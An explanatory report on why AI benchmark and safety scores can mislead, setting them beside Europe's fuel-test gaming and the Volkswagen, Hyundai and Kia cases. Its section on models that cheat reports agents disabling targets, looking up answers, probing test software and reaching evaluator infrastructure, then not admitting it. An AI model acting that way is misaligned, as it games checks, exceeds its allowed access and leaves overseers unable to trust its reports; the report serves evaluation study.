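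Three points is probably too much, because the variants all answer the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the variation between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by collecting 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. Scores from single runs had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at temperature zero, the least random setting. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the better of two about 0.8. Epoch's comparison of GPQA scores could not have detected an excess of 0.8 points. A team can also select high scores unintentionally if it looks for a bug, fixes something and reruns the test only after a disappointing result.

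The same applies to safety scores. If a developer picks the candidate model with the highest refusal rate and then publishes that rate, the number will be somewhat too high unless the developer retests the model after choosing it.

### Llama 4 and the chatbot leaderboard

Meta's Llama 4 made selection a public issue in April 2025. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, is a website that rates models by asking visitors to enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick entered in second place, but Meta had submitted what it called an "experimental chat version". The Decoder reported that the experimental version dropped to fifth after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this model was customised to please human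 voters. They then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account may be second-hand, since he had played almost no part in Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's article on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Epoch's rerun of Maverick on GPQA Diamond showed no clear sign of fudging.

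*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the leaderboard published three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to the release, and Google 10 in the first three months of the year. Companies did not have to publish the results for variants they dropped. The researchers then submitted two identical copies of one model as if they were different. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

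Arena correctly replied that the two ratings were within each other's margins of error, but the problem remains because a developer that picks the best of many entries exploits luck. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of quality between variants, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins on the identical copies suggest a gain somewhere in between. They were about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good entries would then be rated about 21 points too high. That is small beside the fall from second place to 32nd, which probably had far more to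 do with Meta's use of a different model than with luck.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the study's authors, including both lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena also fairly pointed out that if the variants differ in quality, testing many of them helps a company find a better model. Only the part of the lead that came from luck is misleading, and new votes gradually remove it.

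Arena has since changed its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants a listing shortly before release must confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the listing if the two differ. Developers may still test several variants privately and see the results before choosing one.

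### Choosing the benchmark or the analysis

A developer can also choose which tests to report. NIST found that DeepSeek V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported than on those NIST had chosen. Developers also choose how to analyse their results, and Chan describes a case in which this made a model look safer. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, a task it divided into five stages. Access to the model improved experts' scores at all five stages and students' scores at three. But OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated hypotheses, applied a statistical correction that made the standard for a significant result five times stricter, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that adding them together gives a significant effect for experts.

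Chan's analysis came after the results were known, so readers could suspect Chan, too, of choosing a method for the result it gave. Repeating the experiment would not settle which analysis is right. The dispute would not have arisen if OpenAI had published its method of analysis before collecting the data, or if both sides had agreed on one.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

A model may learn a benchmark's questions and answers in training if they are on the public internet. Researchers call this contamination. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered of each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI had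 first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which are worth about 6 percentage points on the 500-problem test.

Flawed problems in the same benchmark lowered scores. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. For example, some automatic checks required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, so a working repair failed. A model that had never seen the answers could hardly have scored much above 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

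An outsider who repeats a contaminated test will get the same inflated score, because the model has already trained on the answers. Only new or private questions can reveal the problem. Safety tests can be contaminated too. A model trained on the harmful requests in a refusal test may refuse those requests but still answer them when they are reworded.

Many safety tests also rely on a second model to grade the answers. Epoch says the choice of this model can have a "sizable impact" on a score but gives no figure. In a hypothetical case, a grader misses one harmful reply in five and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50. If 20% of a model's replies are harmful, the grader will report 17.6%, making the model look slightly safer than it is. If only 1% are harmful, it will report 2.8%, making the model look less safe than it is, and most of the flagged replies will be false alarms.

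### Models that cheat on the task

An agent with access to a computer may pass a test without doing the work. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the agency's old test records for such cases. On two public benchmarks, models had obtained a solution by cheating in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records for each type of cheating, but on an internal hacking test they had done so in 4.8% of the records. In most of the cases on the hacking test, the model disabled the target instead of breaking into it as intended, and the scoring software counted this as success.

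Rates of attempted cheating are now much higher, at least in AISI's hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as a shortcut that lies outside the task or breaks its rules. The word does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI studied five models, with 475 runs of each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

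| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models looked for answers online, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software. In one task, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's own infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI found these attempts by having another language model read the record of each run. AISI had checked this monitor against examples people had found by hand, but the monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that training methods affect the rate considerably.

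When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of the forbidden actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score. It believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it cannot be certain.

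An attempt to cheat does not always change the score. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools and its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing repair in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. Those successes made up about 55 points of its score, but when Cursor blocked access to the answers, the score fell by only 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so Opus could apparently solve most of those problems by itself. The score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

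METR ran into the opposite difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could not tell what the model would have done without cheating. METR estimates a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, it uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

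| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each way of handling the runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, which Cursor's result makes doubtful, and counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a high estimate. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research work, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark results supplied by OpenAI itself.

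### Bad faith and what a rerun can detect

Few of these causes require dishonesty. A developer may set a small token budget to save money, train on leaked answers without noticing, or not know that its model cheated. A developer acts in bad faith when it knows that a result is misleading and hides the reason, for example by submitting a special version as if it were the product, deliberately training on the test answers, or withholding a bad safety result. The score alone rarely shows which of these happened. Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name, and outsiders still disagree about whether that was adequate disclosure.

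Repeating the developer's test on the released model would expose some of the causes whether or not anyone acted in bad faith:

| Cause | Would a rerun of the same test expose it? |
|---|---|
| Low computing budget or poor tools | No, if the outsider copies the settings |
| Different version from the released one | Yes, if the difference is large enough |
| Luckiest of several runs | Often, if the excess is larger than the outsider's own error |
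| Favourable choice of benchmarks | No |
| Leaked answers | No |
| Faulty answer key or grader | No, unless the outsider checks the marking |
| Cheating by the model | Only if someone examines the transcripts |

Rerunning a developer's test is best for catching special versions of the model and lucky runs, the usual ways to exaggerate what a model can do, but it rarely catches weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out the model's full abilities. Weak elicitation is the error most likely to hide a dangerous ability. To detect it, an outsider has to depart from the developer's settings and use more computing power, better tools and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

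## How did official fuel figures drift away from road use?

Rerunning an AI test with the developer's own settings repeats any flaw in them. Europe's official fuel test for cars had a similar weakness, because the carmaker supplied the resistance values for the rollers. Until the WLTP replaced it, the test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015) point out in *From laboratory to road*, a report for the research nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), that the NEDC was not originally designed to measure fuel use. The test gave figures for both fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2), which rise and fall together because nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as CO2.

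### How a legal test could flatter a car

The procedure began on an outdoor track, where technicians accelerated the car to about 120 km/h, put it in neutral and recorded how it slowed down. The farther the car rolled, the lower its resistance. They then set the laboratory rollers to match the resistance measured on the track.

Lower resistance on the track meant less work for the engine in the laboratory, so makers had a reason to modify the test car. The economists Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, draw on press and industry accounts of makers removing side mirrors and roof racks, taping over seams in the bodywork and over-inflating the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid such modifications. Makers could also choose favourable tracks, tyres and weather.

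Carmakers could lower the figures further in the laboratory. They could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine burned less fuel to generate electricity. The rules allowed small departures from the prescribed speeds, which let a skilled driver accelerate more gently. They also allowed a range of temperatures, and a warm laboratory saved fuel because cold oil makes an engine work harder. The test car could contain early parts that differed from those in production, and its air conditioning stayed off. Engineers could also tune the engine to run efficiently at the speeds used in the test. None of this required a defeat device, which weakens a car's emission controls outside the test.

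Suppose a second laboratory with no interest in a low figure bought the same model from a dealer and repeated the roller test. It would catch the early parts, the full battery and the special driving, because its own run would not include them. But if it set its rollers to the maker's resistance values, its result would still benefit from the taped seams and hard tyres. It would need its own track test to catch those. Even then, it would miss the engine tuning and the switched-off air conditioning, because every correct run of the test includes them. A false resistance value is therefore part of the replication gap if the second laboratory repeats the whole procedure, and part of the test-to-use gap if it repeats only the laboratory part.

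Outsiders rarely had the maker's resistance values to make this check. In the 2017 edition of the ICCT report, Tietge, Mock and colleagues noted that regulators did not verify these values and the public could not see them. When independent organisations measured resistance, they got higher values than the makers had submitted.

### The gap from 2001 to 2016

The ICCT has compared official figures with road figures since 2012. Its latest report, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the average gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% for those registered in 2016. At those rates, a car with an official consumption of 5.0 litres per 100 km would have used 5.2 litres on the road if registered in 2001 and almost 6.9 if registered in 2016.

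Earlier editions give higher figures. One gives the widely quoted 42%, and the next, by Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), gives 39% for 2017.

| ICCT report | Data | Gap in 2001 | Latest gap under the NEDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tietge and colleagues, 2015 | 11 sources, about 0.6 million cars | 8% | 40% (2014) |
| Tietge and colleagues, 2017 | 14 sources, about 1.1 million cars | 9% | 42% (2016) |
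| Tietge and colleagues, 2019 | 15 sources, about 1.3 million cars | 8% | 39% (2017) |
| Díaz and colleagues, 2026 | One German website | 4% | about 37% (2016, the peak) |

The ICCT got 42% by averaging 39% for private cars and 45% for company cars, assuming that each had an equal share of the new-car market. Company drivers often don't pay for their own fuel and do more motorway driving. For these years, the 2026 report relies on Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers, mostly of private cars, log their fuel use and distance. In the 2017 report, that website alone gave 7% for 2001 and 38% for 2016, so the choice of sources accounts for most of the difference between 42% and 37%.

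Changes in method probably account for the rest. Díaz and colleagues weighted each car by how many of its kind were registered, and they counted slightly less CO2 per litre of fuel than the ICCT did in 2024. For petrol, the conversion factor is 2.6% lower, which alone would reduce a 7% gap to about 4%. The 37% figure is a fairly good estimate for private driving in Germany, while the 42% figure is a rougher estimate for a European mix of drivers.

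The gap had stopped growing by then. ICCT (2016) had already put it at 42% for 2015, and the 2019 report confirmed that it had levelled off. In 2015 the ICCT had projected that the gap would keep growing, to about 49% by 2020, if the NEDC remained in use.

When the gap grows, official figures overstate the real improvement. The average official CO2 figure for new EU cars fell from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118 in 2016. Adding the gaps of 9% and 42% from the 2017 report gives a fall from about 185 to 168 grams, so only about a third of the official improvement occurred on the road. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) found that between 2009 and 2022 official emissions fell by 19.5% (with newer test results converted to the NEDC scale) and on-road emissions by 5.8%. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) gives a higher estimate, with half of official changes showing up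 in real driving.

### Where the gap came from

The 2015 report includes an estimate, made with the consultancy Element Energy, of what caused the gap for private cars. It rose from about 10% in 2002 to about 35% in 2014, and the 2014 gap had four parts:

| Source of the gap | Share of the 2014 gap |
|---|---|
| Flexibility in the laboratory test | More than half |
| Flexibility in measuring road and air resistance | About a quarter |
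| Technology that saves more in the test than on the road | About a tenth |
| Other factors, mainly equipment switched off in the test | About a tenth |

Stop-start systems, one example of the technology, switch the engine off when the car is standing still. They save fuel on the road, but less than in the NEDC, because cars spent much of that test stationary. By the same estimate, few cars had such systems in 2002, and makers hardly exploited the resistance measurement.

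These shares come from published studies and the judgement of testing experts, not from a single experiment. Their total closely matches the road data for private cars, but the ICCT had been publishing road data for three years by then, which weakens the agreement as evidence. In a later estimate cited in the 2017 report, resistance values account for more than a third of the gap.

The shares give a rough idea of how much of the gap a retest could have found. A car with an official consumption of 5.0 litres that uses 6.75 on the road has a gap of 35%. If the laboratory's share of that gap was 55% and an impartial second laboratory could remove all of it, the second laboratory would measure about 6.0 litres with the maker's resistance values and about 6.4 with its own. The remaining 0.35 litres would appear only on the road. These are upper limits, since some of the laboratory share reflects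 ordinary differences between rollers and roads.

### When the score began to cost money

For about a decade, advertisements and labels carried the NEDC figure, but no binding fuel standard was based on it. The European Union announced a CO2 standard in 2007, passed it in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. A maker's new cars had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight. The fine was €5 per car for the first gram over the limit and rose to €95 for each gram beyond the third. A maker that had stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 per car. If a maker sold a million cars a year and was at least four grams over the limit, lowering its test average by one gram could save it €95 million a year. France and Spain also tied car taxes to the NEDC figure in 2008, followed by Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

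Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records to see how the gap between official fuel figures and road use changed. Travelcard, a Dutch company, supplied data on 66 million visits to filling stations between January 2004 and May 2015. Most of the drivers had company cars. At each visit the card recorded the litres bought, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. Many readings were plainly wrong, so the economists removed unreliable drivers and entries, leaving 24 million visits by 266,000 drivers in more than 2,500 kinds of car.

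They divided the litres bought by the distance since the previous visit and multiplied by 100 to get the road consumption. The gap for that visit was then

(road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

On an average visit to the filling station, a driver bought 45 litres after driving 671 km, which is 6.7 litres per 100 km. If the car's official figure was 5.0, the gap was 34%. When a driver only half fills the tank, the car's fuel use looks too low on that visit and too high on a later one, but such errors largely cancel out over many visits.

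The gap between official and road fuel consumption varied between 12% and 20% for models released up to 2006, then rose to almost 55% for 2014 models. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models, while road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured gains in fuel economy since the policy began were false. Their estimate agrees with the rough calculation from the ICCT's averages, although the two are not fully independent because both used Travelcard data.

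"False" here means only that the gain did not appear on the road. The term covers both taped seams and stop-start systems that saved more fuel in the test than in traffic. If the ICCT's shares are right, most of the false gain came from flexibility in the test procedure.

### Other explanations for the rise

The timing fits the policy, but other things changed after 2007. Roads may have become busier, fuel prices moved, and people may have driven differently. Reynaert and Sallee accounted for this by comparing older and newer models driven in the same month, when all drivers faced the same prices and similar traffic. They also compared versions of the same model and allowed for fuel type and annual distance. With these adjustments, the gap for 2014 models was 41 percentage points higher than for the oldest models, compared with 43 without them. Also allowing for the age of the car reduced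 the difference to 34 points. The difference was 46 points when they used only each driver's first and last visits, which reduces the effect of mistyped odometer readings.

Driving style affects fuel use but hardly explains the trend. According to the 2017 ICCT report, the gap among Spritmonitor.de users was 7 points lower for drivers who described themselves as economical than for balanced drivers, and 9 points higher for speedy drivers. The gap grew in all three groups, and each group's share of drivers barely changed.

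A small part of the gap's growth is arithmetic, because a fixed difference in grams becomes a larger percentage as the official figure falls. According to the 2015 report, a constant difference of 15 grams would have raised the gap from 8% in 2001 to 12% in 2014, but the website's data showed a gap of 37%.

Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery charged from the mains, are a more serious complication because their gaps are very large and Dutch company fleets bought many of them. Reynaert and Sallee do not mention them when describing how they selected their sample. But when the ICCT excluded plug-in hybrids from the Travelcard data, the gap still rose from 8% for cars built in 2005 to 50% for those built in 2014. The Dutch figure for 2014 is high even for company cars, for which the ICCT's average across several countries was 45% that year, so it should not be taken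 as representative of Europe as a whole.

The pattern across individual models also points to the test as a cause of the gap. The ICCT found that the gap tended to jump after a redesign, when a car needed a new certificate. For example, it surged after new generations of the Volkswagen Passat in 2010 and the Mercedes A-Class in 2012. Drivers have no reason to change their habits when a model is redesigned. But a redesign brings both a better-prepared test car and new technology that suits the test, so we can't tell from the jumps how much each contributed.

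This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the law, because the law applied to every maker at once and left no unregulated makers to compare. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, though they can think of no plausible alternative explanation. They also cite a study of Japan by the economist Shinsuke Tanaka, who compared cars on either side of a threshold in the country's standard and also found evidence of manipulation.

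The United States also has binding fuel standards, but in ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017), Tietge said that the American gap had grown much less and credited independent checks on cars already in use. According to Reynaert and Sallee, American rules also specify the test car and procedure much more explicitly. American fuel labels include a correction for road driving as well. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but it suggests that a legal target distorts a score most when the rules are loose and nobody checks the result.

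### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee then asked whether car buyers were worse off. In their model, a firm can meet a fuel standard by improving the car, which adds to the cost of every car it makes, or by improving the score, which they treat as a one-off expense. Let x be the car's true fuel consumption and g the part that the firm hides. The official figure is then x − g, and the standard requires

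x − g ≤ σ

where σ is the limit. Hiding a tenth of a litre helps the firm comply exactly as much as saving one.

Gaming, their word for hiding consumption in this way, affects buyers' choices and the prices they pay. Buyers who believe the official figure may choose the wrong car, or buy one when they otherwise would not. Without a standard, they also pay more, because the car seems better than it is. A binding standard can reverse this price effect. To comply honestly, a firm has to raise the prices of cars that use a lot of fuel or fit expensive technology, while a firm that games the test avoids those costs and passes some of the saving on to buyers.

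To find out which effect is larger, the economists estimated what buyers in seven European countries had been willing to pay before 2008, then simulated the Dutch market of 2007. The main simulation assumed that the standard required a 5% cut in official fuel consumption, that firms achieved all of it by gaming the test, and that buyers were completely fooled.

| Case | Effect of wrong choices | Effect of prices | Net effect per household |
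|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | −€17 | −€7 | −€24 |
| Honest firms would comply by selling fewer thirsty cars | −€17 | +€232 | +€215 |
| Honest firms would comply with cheap fuel-saving technology | −€17 | −€358 | −€375 |

The second row is the basis for Reynaert and Sallee's conclusion that buyers gained on balance, which they kept in the version published in an economics journal (2021). The gain shrank to €73 or €126 when they assumed that honest firms would use more expensive technology. In the last row, the technology costs less than the fuel it saves, so honest compliance would have benefited buyers and gaming deprived them of that benefit. Engineering studies for the EU supported that assumption, but many economists suspect that such studies leave out hidden costs. Whether buyers gained from gaming depends on which view is right.

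The ICCT, by contrast, describes the gap as a loss to buyers of about €400 a year in unexpected fuel costs. The two findings are compatible because they use different comparisons. The ICCT compares the real fuel bill with the bill implied by the official figure. Reynaert and Sallee also count the real fuel bill, but they compare the buyer's position with what it would have been if firms had complied honestly. In that case, cars would have cost more or buyers would have had to accept different ones.

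In the simulation, a firm that refused to game while all its rivals did so lost 16% of its profit under the standard and 10% without it. A firm that gamed alone gained 38% under the standard and 20% without it. These figures leave out the cost of gaming and the risk of punishment, but they fit the Dutch data, in which the gap rose for each of the ten most common brands.

Reynaert and Sallee left the harm from emissions out of their calculation of buyers' gains because they wanted to know how gaming affected buyers. They do not claim that it was good for society. In their main case, gaming raised the average fuel consumption of new cars by 6.3% compared with honest compliance and increased sales by 4.6%. Most of the harm from the extra CO2 falls on future generations and people outside Europe, who do not benefit from the lower car prices. Using a value of $40 per ton of carbon, Reynaert and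 Sallee estimate that the emission reductions that did not happen across Europe were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

Honest compliance is not necessarily the better outcome, even after counting that harm. When firms in the simulation complied honestly by shifting their sales, the median car price rose by €1,860, and the reduction in emissions would have justified the cost only if each ton avoided was worth at least €286. The case for honesty would be much stronger with cheaper technology. Gaming can also leave the climate worse off than having no standard. If firms comply only on paper and buyers believe the figures, cars seem cheaper to run, so people buy more of them and total emissions can rise.

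## How were false vehicle certifications made and discovered?

European rules left carmakers room to lower their fuel consumption figures by taping seams and testing in warm laboratories. In four other cases, involving Volkswagen, Hyundai and Kia, Mitsubishi, and Daihatsu, authorities concluded that the carmakers had broken the rules. Volkswagen's case is the most unusual of the four because its test results were accurate. Its American diesel cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog, in official laboratory tests. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

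### How the software recognised a test

Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice contains a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. According to that statement, Volkswagen engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel in 2006 for the American market, where a stricter NOx limit was about to take effect. Their supervisors realised they could not meet the limit with a car that enough people would buy. The engineers instead adapted an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that gave the car two modes, one for laboratory tests and one for the road.

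The test's pattern of speeds is public, so the software could compare the car's movements with it. EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*, lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs. The car ran its emission controls fully when these matched a test, and at much reduced strength otherwise.

Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine cleaned its exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea in water. The software injected less on the road than in tests, which let the company fit a smaller tank, leaving more room for luggage, and let the car go longer between services.

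If the software mistook a test for ordinary driving, the car would fail certification. The opposite mistake would make the car run clean on the road, but Volkswagen had not designed the exhaust system of the 2.0-litre cars to work that way for long. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during tests on laboratory rollers. Volkswagen added the new function to cars already on the road during maintenance, and told owners and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

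A second laboratory could have repeated the official test perfectly and passed every one of these cars. The replication gap was close to zero, and the problem was entirely that the cars performed differently on the road than in the test.

### The West Virginia road tests

The ICCT, which tracked Europe's fuel gap, paid for the study that exposed this. European diesels were known to emit too much NOx on the road, and the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that cars built for America's stricter limit did better. It was not looking for fraud, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. The team had planned to test near the university and in Florida, but could not find suitable cars there and moved to southern California.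 The move brought in the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which had a certification laboratory nearby. According to slides from West Virginia University (2019), serendipity played "a major role".

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported tests of three diesel cars, including two Volkswagens. Two of the cars were rented and one was borrowed from its owner. Portable instruments in each car analysed its exhaust on motorways, in city traffic and up a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) also ran the two Volkswagens through the official test on rollers. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

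| Car | NOx treatment | Official test on rollers | Road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The team could rule out most of the harmless explanations. On the rollers, the portable instruments measured nearly a fifth less NOx from the Passat than CARB's equipment did, so they were not reading too high. None of the cars had stored a fault code. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the road tests began with the engine warm and the official test included a cold start, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The cars were heavier on the road than in the laboratory, but only by about a tenth. The Jetta did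 emit more while it burned soot out of its particle filter, but the increase of between 19% and 97% on the affected routes was far too small to explain a factor of 15.

The team also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km. The car averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h, so the hardware could work on the road. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the catalyst might be too small for the car, or that the maker might be saving urea so drivers could refill it less often. The second guess was close to Audi's actual motive with the 3.0-litre engine, but the team did not accuse anyone of installing a defeat device. Their report called the cars A, B and C and limited its conclusions to those three.

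That caution was reasonable, because a high road result does not prove cheating. The BMW met the limit on most roads, which showed that a diesel on sale in America could do so, but it too went far over on the mountain route. A high result also broke no rule in itself, because the United States did not then require cars of this kind to meet the limit in road tests. The regulators had to find out why the results differed.

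### From an odd result to an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the findings in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. According to the plea agreement, supervisors chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October, staff told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the results. In December, the company announced a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem with new software.

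CARB began testing recalled cars in May 2015 and reported its findings in a letter to the company that September. The cars' NOx emissions on the road had fallen somewhat but were still far too high. CARB then devised a laboratory test that repeated one phase of the official test on rollers. The recalled car injected more urea after starting, but not enough to control NOx for the rest of the run, even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. Hills, traffic and driving style could not explain this result, because the car was tested in a laboratory. The official test had missed the fault, which appeared when CARB repeated a single phase of it.

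Volkswagen confessed only when test results were followed by a threat from American regulators not to certify its 2016 models, which it could not sell without certification. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the California Air Resources Board (CARB) that concealed the cheating. The next day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, almost a year and a half after it learned of the study. EPA and CARB made the matter public on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that all three generations of the 2.0-litre engine had a second set of controls meant only for certification tests.

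The California Air Resources Board (CARB) had used the same threat earlier that year with the 3.0-litre engine, but it did not expose the defeat device. In January CARB refused to approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi said in a presentation on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day. After the September admission CARB stopped relying on such assurances. On 2 November it told Volkswagen that it had run screening tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg that went beyond the standard ones (California Air Resources Board, 2015). Volkswagen issued a denial that day, but on 19 November Audi admitted that the engine had a defeat device.

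Volkswagen had sold about 585,000 of the affected cars in the United States, including some sold as Porsches. Shortly before the company's admission, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. That sum excludes the cost of buying back cars and compensating their owners.

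### False resistance figures at Hyundai, Kia and Mitsubishi

Hyundai and Kia understated the resistance values that laboratories use to set their rollers. EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) explains that the agency found the error in 2012, when it ran its own track tests of resistance on production cars from many makers. EPA could compare its measurements with the companies' own values because American rules required makers to state them when they applied for a certificate.

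EPA then examined how the two companies had obtained their values. The companies had tested at temperatures that suited their cars and prepared the tyres for the best results. In some cases they had relied mainly on runs with a tailwind. They had also picked favourable results from a large number of runs instead of taking the average, much as an AI developer might publish the best of ten scores. Each choice lowered the values, and the combined effect was large.

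Whether this was deliberate is disputed. WardsAuto's *Hyundai/Kia to Pay $360 Million Penalty for 2012 MPG, Emissions Restatements* (2014) reported that Hyundai blamed a "data processing error" and its reading of the rules. In a fuller statement that Conceptcarz reproduced, the company argued that the rules gave makers broad latitude over test conditions. No court ruled on the question because the case was settled. But every choice that EPA described made the cars look better, whereas honest errors should sometimes make them look worse.

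The companies corrected the ratings of many cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, set up a program to repay owners for the extra fuel. In 2014 they agreed to pay a $100 million penalty covering about 1.18 million cars. They also gave up emission credits for 4.75 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, or about four tonnes per car over its lifetime. EPA valued the credits at more than $200 million and expected audits and other corrective measures to cost about $50 million more.

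Giving up the credits only returned the companies to where honest figures would have put them, so most of the deterrence had to come from the penalty. Suppose a firm keeps $200 million in credits if nobody notices the false figures, but loses the credits and pays a $100 million penalty if somebody does. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the chance of discovery is above two in three. Repaying owners and losing their trust would lower that threshold, but extra sales from a flattering fuel figure would raise it.

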